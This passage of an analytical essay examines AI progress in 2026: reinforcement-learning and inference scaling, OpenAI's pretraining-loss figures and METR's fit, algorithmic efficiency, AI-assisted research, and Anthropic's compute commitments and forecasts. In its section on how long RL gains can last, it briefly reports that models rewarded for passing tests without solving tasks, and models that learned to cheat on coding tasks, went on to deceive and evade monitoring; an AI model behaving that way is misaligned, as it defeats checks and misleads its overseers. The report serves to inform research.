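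When training was the main route to a better model, everyone who used a given model got the same quality. Now a customer who pays more can get a better answer from the same generation. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions that use more compute on each question. On Epoch AI's scores, a rough measure of their advantage, GPT-5 Pro was 0.3 points above GPT-5, and the gap was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. When the best models improve by 14 points a year, 3 points is about eleven weeks of progress, so on these figures people who cannot afford the best performance at launch get it fairly soon. However, the uncertainty in each score is about as large as the gap, and an average over many benchmarks may understate the advantage on the hardest tasks.

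### How long the gains can last

The period when RL could be scaled up quickly because it used only a small share of training compute was bound to be short. Epoch AI expected RL to use as much compute as pretraining within about a year of GPT-5. Once it does, increasing RL compute tenfold means increasing total training compute more than fivefold. From then on, RL can grow only about as fast as the total supply of compute.

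Beyond that point, developers can raise the limit on performance by using a larger base model, or they can train on new kinds of task, each with its own scaling curve. This makes suitable tasks a scarce input, as text is for pretraining, because each task must have a reliable checker and not be too hard for the model.

RL is particularly vulnerable to flaws in its checkers, because it rewards whatever scores well. A model that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it, so a rising RL curve can overstate what the model has learned. Anthropic research from November 2025, which 极客慢生活 describes, found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and to evade monitoring, including in situations unlike their training.

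So far the trend has lasted longer than a short boom would have. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI in June 2026, slightly above the line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models. No model in Epoch AI's data from the following two months beat that score, and by late July the best of them, Claude Opus 5, was about 2 points below the line. That gap is within the normal scatter, and two months is too short to call a slowdown. By then OpenAI was also lowering its pretraining loss again, so the newest scores no longer isolate what RL and inference contribute.

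## The fast fall in pretraining loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. For almost three years the loss had hardly changed, except in GPT-4.5. It began to fall quickly in early 2026, most likely because OpenAI returned to larger training runs and used in them the research it had built up during the pause. The published figures cannot confirm this explanation, because they do not include training compute.

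### OpenAI's figures and METR's fit

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses that Pachocki gave. The table adds those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which come from a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.903 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
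| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight segments that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the earlier segment and about 0.156 a year on the later one, which is 7.1 times as steep. Perplexity therefore falls by 2.2% a year on the earlier segment and 14.4% a year on the later one. GPT-4o's perplexity of 2.47 would drop to 2.41 after a year at the earlier rate, or to 2.11 at the later rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model, whose loss is even lower.

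The factor of seven is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Techkoll reports that METR's own range is four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The steep segment covers only about nine months, and it starts from a loss worse than OpenAI's earlier best. GPT-4.5 had reached 0.876 in February 2025, and OpenAI did not match that until GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If only record lows are counted, progress became about four times as fast. The record fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, assuming that model dates from autumn 2026.

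Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's faster rate, OpenAI would reach that range five or six months after reaching 0.76. But nobody has a formula that predicts what such a model could do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the vertical axis of OpenAI's graph.

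### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

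The bend is sharp at OpenAI and faint at Anthropic, which suggests that much of OpenAI's acceleration was a recovery from its own flat stretch. If an industry-wide cause had produced the break, such as AI systems suddenly becoming good at research, it should have appeared at both companies, though perhaps not in the same month.

The levels of the two curves are still not comparable. Different tokenizers are one reason, and that problem has a standard remedy, which Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for an open model-building project, describes. Instead of averaging the loss over tokens, researchers add it up over the whole text and divide by the text's length in bytes:

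bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 900. A loss of 0.90 per token with the first and 1.00 with the second both equal 0.32 bits per byte, so the two models predict the file equally well. OpenAI and Anthropic would still need to test on the same text, and neither is likely to share its private code. Until they agree on a shared test, the safest comparison is between the early and late slopes within each company's series, because a constant difference in token length cancels out.

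### Did the test favour the newer models?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible. Such an artefact could arise in at least three ways, some more plausible than others.

A change of tokenizer is a poor explanation for the fall in loss. A new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 19% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.903 to 0.76 without better prediction. New tokenizers usually split text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. However, if OpenAI's change of tokenizer after GPT-4 reduced the number of tokens by 5%, it would have hidden about 0.05 of earlier progress, and METR's factor of seven would shrink to perhaps four or five.

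The small test set is also only a limited concern. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses and leave the differences between models mostly unchanged.

The training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. A developer can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code, without making it any better at predicting prose. Raschka gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI had also trained its newer models on other parts of its codebase, they would have learned the company's naming habits and favourite libraries, and that alone would lower their loss on the held-out part. Among models with downloadable parameters, Ivanov got similar results whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a miscellaneous collection. That makes an effect limited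 to code less likely, but it does not exclude one at OpenAI. Anthropic's curve can't settle this, because it was also measured on code. A second curve for OpenAI's models, measured on recent novels or court judgments, would be an easy way to find out.

### How much compute is behind a fall in loss?

Even a perfectly measured loss is not enough to calculate how much compute produced it. The calculation also depends on the loss floor, and OpenAI has not published one for its code.

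Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50 (both figures are made up) and the reducible loss shrinks as C^(−0.15), where C is compute. With a floor of E, the increase in compute that would produce this fall is:

[(0.60 − E) / (0.50 − E)]^(1/0.15)

| Floor | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3.4 times |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 6.8 times |
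| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 15 times |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | about 100 times |

The developer has removed a sixth of the reducible loss if the floor is 0, and half of it if the floor is 0.40. The compute needed also depends on the exponent, and analysts who assume no floor usually fit a smaller exponent. With OpenAI's 2020 exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the same fall would take 38 times the compute.

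The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's real losses. The next table uses the made-up exponent of 0.15 again, with three different floors. It covers the fall from GPT-4o's level to 0.76 and a further fall to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range.

| Assumed floor | From 0.903 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.50 | 19 times | 8 times |
| 0.60 | 71 times | 46 times |

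These are multiples of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A developer could get a factor of 19 from 19 times as many operations, a method 19 times as efficient, or some combination, and the chart of losses would be the same.

The table is also relevant to forecasts that extend METR's steeper line. As the loss approaches its floor, each further drop of 0.01 needs a larger multiple of effective compute. For loss to keep falling in a straight line over time, effective compute would therefore have to grow at an ever-increasing rate, so the line has to flatten eventually, even without any setbacks.

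### How fast methods improve

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and he adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so some of the best models of 2026 used less than three times the compute of a far weaker model from two years earlier. Part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, so Kaplan's statement covers more than pretraining.

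Outside estimates also point to fast progress. An Epoch AI study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the losses of 231 models, along with their dates and training compute, to separate better methods from larger runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets its result beside two others:

- Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year.
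- Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year.
- Gundlach and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the falling price of AI performance, put it at about 3 times a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a higher estimate, about sixfold a year. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, which also improve through training after pretraining, so it probably overstates how fast pretraining alone has improved.

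Better methods include better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better text and better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not have been a fair measure when the training text varied. Over the six years, better text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two were largely independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

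Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting the work into the chips' memory, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text.

### Improvements that need scale

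Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 times a year, which is well below the estimates for leading models. Differences in benchmarks and methods may explain some of the gap, but one cause is that many improvements help more at larger scales.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a second 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, examined the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which earlier work had put at a factor of about 22,000. Small experiments on the main innovations, combined with estimates from the literature for the rest, accounted for a factor of less than 100. Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. The transformer has a larger scaling exponent, so its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The gains from many of the other innovations tested did not grow with compute.

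Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, as an example of a design whose benefit grows with scale. In his made-up numbers, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that tried it only in small runs might well have dropped it.

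An efficiency figure therefore needs a stated scale. "Three times a year" may be right for a company whose runs are also growing but too high for a university group whose budget stays the same. For the same reason, a company that slows its compute growth also loses some algorithmic progress.

### Stored research and larger runs

gw argues that public information already explains most of OpenAI's acceleration and criticises METR for leaving this out of its report. By this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used a stock of computing power it had not yet put into pretraining for several progressively larger runs. The dates fit. METR's break comes at about the time of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming together. gw puts five to six months between that model and GPT-6.2, and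 outside estimates of the length of the largest training runs are usually three to four months, so there was time for another one. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and does not claim that it is definitely true.

Two years of progress and a larger run could also explain the size of the fall. With the assumed floor of 0.50, the fall from 0.903 to 0.76 needs 19 times the effective compute. Progress that triples effective compute each year supplies a factor of nine over two years, and a run about twice as large supplies the rest. With a floor of 0.60, the run would have to be about eight times as large, still less than the hundredfold increases OpenAI once made between generations.

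Scale-dependent methods would have made the release more abrupt. If some of the ideas from 2024 and 2025 gave large gains only in big runs, they would have looked modest in OpenAI's tests until the company trained a big model again.

Improved methods should have lowered the loss during the flat years as well, but OpenAI probably used them to cut costs instead. A developer with a more efficient method can train either a better model at the same cost or an equally good one for less, and much of OpenAI's work after GPT-4 went into models that were cheaper to run. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 at a fraction of the price. These savings do not appear on a chart of loss, so part of the 2026 break may be a change in how OpenAI used its progress.

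If gw is right, the loss should not keep falling this steeply. A company can release two years of stored research only once, and after that the loss should fall as fast as new research and new chips allow. That could still be faster than before 2026, when OpenAI was hardly trying to lower its loss.

### Did AI speed up the research?

Another possible explanation is that AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI systems. This would have more lasting consequences, because faster progress in 2026 could lead to still faster progress in 2027. Don't Worry About the Vase takes OpenAI's figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

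AI has changed how researchers work. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa calculated in *Notes*, METR's page of informal research updates, that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

Doubling a researcher's productivity does not double the speed of research. Suppose half of a project's time goes into writing code and analysing results, and half into waiting for training runs. Doing the first half twice as fast cuts the total time by a quarter, so research goes 1.33 times as fast. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos was new, Todd similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause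 a large acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best-informed outside study, but it is hard to use. The evaluators had unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain.

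In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend result of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. This account is not entirely consistent with an interview that The News International reported on at the end of November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The steady capability index is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's capability scores stayed on trend while its loss fell sharply.

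Timing is the main reason to doubt that AI assistance explains the start of the fall. The base models that OpenAI released in early 2026 used research from 2024 and 2025, when AI agents were much less capable. AI may well have contributed more to the later models. Pachocki himself expects the big effect to come later. According to Lorica's summary of his view, a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with help from AI.

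Whether such a burst would feed on itself depends partly on the scale problem. Davidson describes models of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms while the stock of chips stays about the same. The key quantity is:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement is more than enough to produce the next, and fades if r is below 1. If past efficiency gains depended on ever larger training runs, then estimates of r based on those gains are too high, since runs would not grow much during a period of accelerating progress.

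Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare each new method with one from only a few months or a year earlier. In his example, again with made-up numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so the efficiency gain looks like a factor of 3.3. To correct for scale, the company should use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

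The corrected figure is about a quarter lower when measured as a growth rate. This correction is modest if r is 2 but decisive if r is 1.2. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Why capability scores did not jump

METR found no sign that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index began rising faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply. One would expect them to if pretraining had improved so much faster.

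Capability scores have risen much more slowly than the fall in loss would suggest. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.027 and Anthropic's capability score rose by 10 points. If later falls had added as many points per unit of loss, a fall of 0.156 a year would have added about 58 points a year. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's similar index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Two models are a weak basis for estimating how many points a given fall in loss adds, and GPT-4.5 probably also benefited from better fine-tuning, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

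One possible explanation is METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed this in a note of 5 December, pointing out that both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so a better base model and better use of tokens can each raise a score. From 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI's models became much better at using tokens while the base models hardly improved, and in 2026 the base models improved quickly. Scores could still have risen at a steady rate throughout if gains from token use slowed as the base models began to improve.

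That last condition is plausible, because by 2026 OpenAI had already made the cheapest increases in reinforcement learning. The hypothesis also fits the history of OpenAI's scores. As nostalgebraist observes, the company's capability trend steepened in 2024, when its loss was flat. But the hypothesis requires two changes to offset each other fairly closely, and there are simpler explanations. The fall in loss may be partly specific to code like OpenAI's, or the indexes may be getting worse at distinguishing the strongest models. Four days before its analysis of the loss figures, METR warned in the title of an update that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

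Evaluators could test METR's idea by limiting every model to short answers. This would remove most of the differences in token use, so if the idea is right, OpenAI's scores should show a break in early 2026 like the one in its loss.

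## Spending commitments and forecasts that assume more compute

AI companies order chips, buildings and power years ahead, so they have to commit before they know whether the rapid fall in loss seen in 2026 will last. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing. Most of what it has ordered would still be useful if progress shifted from pretraining to RL or inference, but the company can pay for it only if demand keeps growing. Many forecasts of AI progress also assume more compute, and a slowdown could delay the predicted milestones by years.

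### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the updated prospectus for its planned sale of shares, is the most detailed public account of one company's plans. It gives a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company saying that "substantially all" of this is for compute and infrastructure. The first version of the prospectus, a week earlier, had left the total blank, so reporters added up different sets of contracts and got totals ranging from $542 billion to about $800 billion.

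Anthropic's compute contracts last from one to 20 years, and some do not start until 2028 or later, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google's share is about $121 billion, SpaceX could receive up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and leases on data centres dedicated to Anthropic add $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% by value of seven agreements worth $630 billion, so it has to pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it.

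Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, about 1% of what Anthropic has since promised its suppliers. The company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

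In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. To show how much growth the commitments require, the table starts from $40 billion a year and gives the time Anthropic would take to spend $895 billion.

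| Annual growth in compute spending | Years to spend $895 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 |
| 2 times | 4.0 |
| 4 times (the recent rate) | 2.5 |

Actual payments will not follow such smooth curves. The commitments are still compatible with a marked slowdown, from quadrupling each year to doubling or less, but not with a halt, because many of the contracts end long before 22 years are up.

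Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Tully expects the share sale to raise about another $100 billion. Together, these would cover little more than a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from sales or from new investors and lenders. Sales grew by 47% in the third quarter, but Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that they had grown by 144% in the quarter before.

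### What Anthropic tells investors about scale

Anthropic warns investors that its ability to build leading models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It expects its revenue growth to decline over time, and says it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Lower prices are another risk. Price cuts and discounts have already reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

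Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors. In a guest column for SiliconANGLE, *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), Jason Bloomberg objects that none explicitly covers diseconomies of scale, which occur when a company's average cost rises as it grows. He doubts that AI companies will have the falling unit costs that made the large cloud providers profitable.

This is a different problem from the diminishing returns in a scaling law. A company could face steeply diminishing returns in training and still serve each customer more cheaply every year. Anthropic's results so far only partly support Bloomberg's claim. The company earned less than 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute in late 2025 and more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. By You's estimate of its spending, the figure then fell to about $1.70, partly because Anthropic needed more capacity than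 its long-term contracts supplied. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more". Growing too fast raised its cost per unit of compute, a problem the long contracts are partly meant to fix.

Beyond the risk of falling prices, Anthropic's revenue depends more directly on better models. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of it comes from models no more than six months old. This does not prove that customers would leave if progress stopped, since they might keep using the last good model. But if only Anthropic's progress stopped, customers could move to a rival at once, while Anthropic's bills would stay the same.

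Investors in Anthropic are betting on research as well as on scaling laws, because the company does not plan to rely on bigger training runs alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. He says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. In November, Anthropic also added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated.

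### Which commitments survive a change of method

Most of Anthropic's compute spending already goes to research and development. For the first half of 2026, Kahn gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development. The second figure may be the total for both, because separate figures would add up to $12.1 billion and imply that compute costs fell from $6.5 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second, while revenue more than doubled. On either reading, research and development took at least three quarters of the compute spending.

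Final training runs probably account for a small part of Anthropic's spending on research compute. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed and Todd's rental price of $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Ten such runs would cost $1.4 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on research compute in those six months. The rest presumably went to experiments, synthetic text, testing and unreleased models. Most of this spending would still have a purpose if the returns to larger pretraining runs fell sharply.

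The equipment is also fairly flexible. The same chips can do pretraining, RL and inference, and Anthropic has built software that assigns each job to one of several kinds of chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But some of the cost is specific to pretraining. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and usually have to be close together. Inference has much less need for either, and a company can spread it over many sites. A company that moved away from pretraining could still use its chips, buildings and electricity, but would have overpaid for the network and for having everything on one site. Spending on a particular method is harder to recover, because a licence for a large text archive is of little use for RL and a collection of RL tasks is of no use for pretraining.

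Chips used for research can be switched to serving customers, but they earn revenue only if customers use them. If Anthropic moved all its research compute to serving customers and wanted to earn the usual revenue from it, those customers would have to use four or five times as much compute. Better methods make this harder because they reduce the compute needed for a given job. Companies may respond by giving models many more jobs, as they have so far, but no scaling law guarantees that.

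Long contracts are also a bet on the price of compute. Todd reports that the price had historically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, a company that fixed its price for five years would end up paying about six times the market price. In early 2026 the price instead rose by 30% in four months. If chips stay scarce, Anthropic's contracts will look cheap, and the ones it cannot cancel may turn out to benefit it.

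### Cloud companies, debt and electricity

The cloud companies that supply Anthropic have to spend the money first. At the start of 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investments that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta, which builds mainly for its own use, $115 billion to $135 billion. They increasingly borrow to fund this spending. The Bank of England warned in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

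Anthropic's deals are an example of "circular" arrangements. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, sell it compute, compete with it and buy its models. Anthropic's promise to spend $121 billion with Google helps Google justify new data centres, and lenders may see that promise as a sign of demand. If Anthropic's sales were lower than expected, Google could lose revenue and the value of its investment at the same time. The Bank also thought that share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

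Physical shortages could slow data-centre growth even if lenders stay willing. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. Asianet Newsable's report on the projection lists the main limits as delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

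The IEA attributes about three quarters of the increase, roughly 390 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities. If we assume that these facilities used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025 and that the work chips do per unit of electricity grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, AI's electricity use would grow by a factor of roughly 1.37 a year and its total compute by about 1.9. A single company's compute can grow faster if it takes a larger share of the total, but the leading companies cannot all do this for long.

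The limits on any single training run are much further away. In 2024, Epoch AI studied power, chip supply, data and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit. That is about 2,000 times as many operations as in a run of 10^26. Companies are short of compute because they have so many uses for it, and a developer willing to cut back on other uses could still train a far larger model.

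### How compute enters forecasts

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra based a forecast mainly on how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which were based on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain.

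She then projected when a developer could afford that much:

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of methods

In her 2020 report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of a large country's GDP. She also assumed that chips would get cheaper and training methods more efficient at steady rates. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

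This approach makes every assumption visible, so critics can change one and see how the forecast changes. Its weakness is that its estimates of the compute required range over 17 orders of magnitude. Developers passed the lowest anchor long ago without building a transformative AI, and the largest Llama 3 model used 38 times as much compute as that anchor. Cotra had given the anchor little weight, so this does not refute her forecast, but it does show that an untested anchor is weak evidence of how much compute is needed.

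*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecasts that the world's supply of AI compute will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, or tenfold by the end of 2027. In the scenario, the leading company releases a model trained with 10^27 operations in late 2025 and builds data centres for a run of 10^28. More compute starts the process, but progress then speeds up mainly because AI systems take over AI research, for which they need chips to run on and to do experiments.

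METR's time-horizon trend, which tracks the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, does not include compute as a variable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a doubling time of 218 days. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month of about 167 hours is roughly eight doublings longer, so the trend would reach it 4.8 years after o1. That date depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long, but only 218 days earlier if o1's horizon had been twice as long.

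So far, horizons have grown faster than the trend predicted. The trend predicted a horizon of about 2.5 hours by February 2026, but Todd gives about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released by then.

### If compute growth slows

Extrapolating the trend also implicitly assumes that compute will keep growing, as it did throughout the years the trend covers. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model what would happen if that growth slowed. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this, they derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute.

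A simplified version shows why. Let H be the horizon, A the efficiency of algorithms and C compute, and suppose that:

H ∝ (A × C)^p and A ∝ C^s

Then H ∝ C^(p(1+s)). The exponent is fixed, so if the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon. Assume that compute grew fourfold a year while the horizon doubled every 218 days:

| Annual growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time for eight doublings |
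|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 218 days | 4.8 years |
| 2 times | 436 days | 9.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 745 days | 16.3 years |

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its future compute and found substantial delays in some cases. For example, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend. Delays are longest for distant milestones, because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. A one-month horizon is further away at 80% reliability than at 50%. Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time but only one-hour tasks 80% of the time, so it was about 3.6 doublings short of a month at 50% reliability and 7.4 at 80%.

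The main question is whether algorithms can improve without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only singularity, which is much the same as Davidson's software intelligence explosion. In its original paper, METR expected compute limits to slow the trend somewhat, but also thought AI would likely automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Todd estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026. If METR was right, automation should take effect at about the same time as a compute slowdown and could offset part of the delay.

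The data cannot show whether compute drove the trend, because compute, research staff and revenue all grew from 2019 to 2025, and anything else that grew at a steady rate would fit the trend equally well. The speed-up since then is also hard to explain with a model that has a fixed ratio between compute and horizons, unless the compute used for RL, which grew much faster than the total, counts for more. Whitfill and colleagues found some experimental evidence for their theory, but they call that evidence limited. Their estimate is best used as a conditional forecast of how long the delay could plausibly be if compute growth slows and nothing replaces it.

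Governments' advisers have mostly declined to choose between such possibilities. An OECD paper on AI trajectories to 2030 set out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judged all four plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 similarly says that progress could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up if AI contributes to AI research. Listing the possibilities is honest, but a grid operator or finance ministry needs probabilities to decide what to build. Planners can at least track compute growth easily. Orders for chips and grid connections come years before the models that use them, so a slowdown in supply should be visible before one in abilities.

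### The record of past forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Members of the public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd put the figure at $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he also greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

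Anyone who bet against the trend in this period would probably have lost, so a forecaster with no specific reason to expect a change should start from the trend, or perhaps from something a little faster. But the questions Todd scored are correlated. Better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue, so one unusually good period for the industry can push most of the results in the same direction.

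Compute growth also did not slow during the period. Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling, so we cannot tell from it how well the trend would hold without that growth. High revenue also does not guarantee a good return. Anthropic's sales beat most expectations, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, though the $2.0 billion in charges for its donation-matching programme exceeded that loss.

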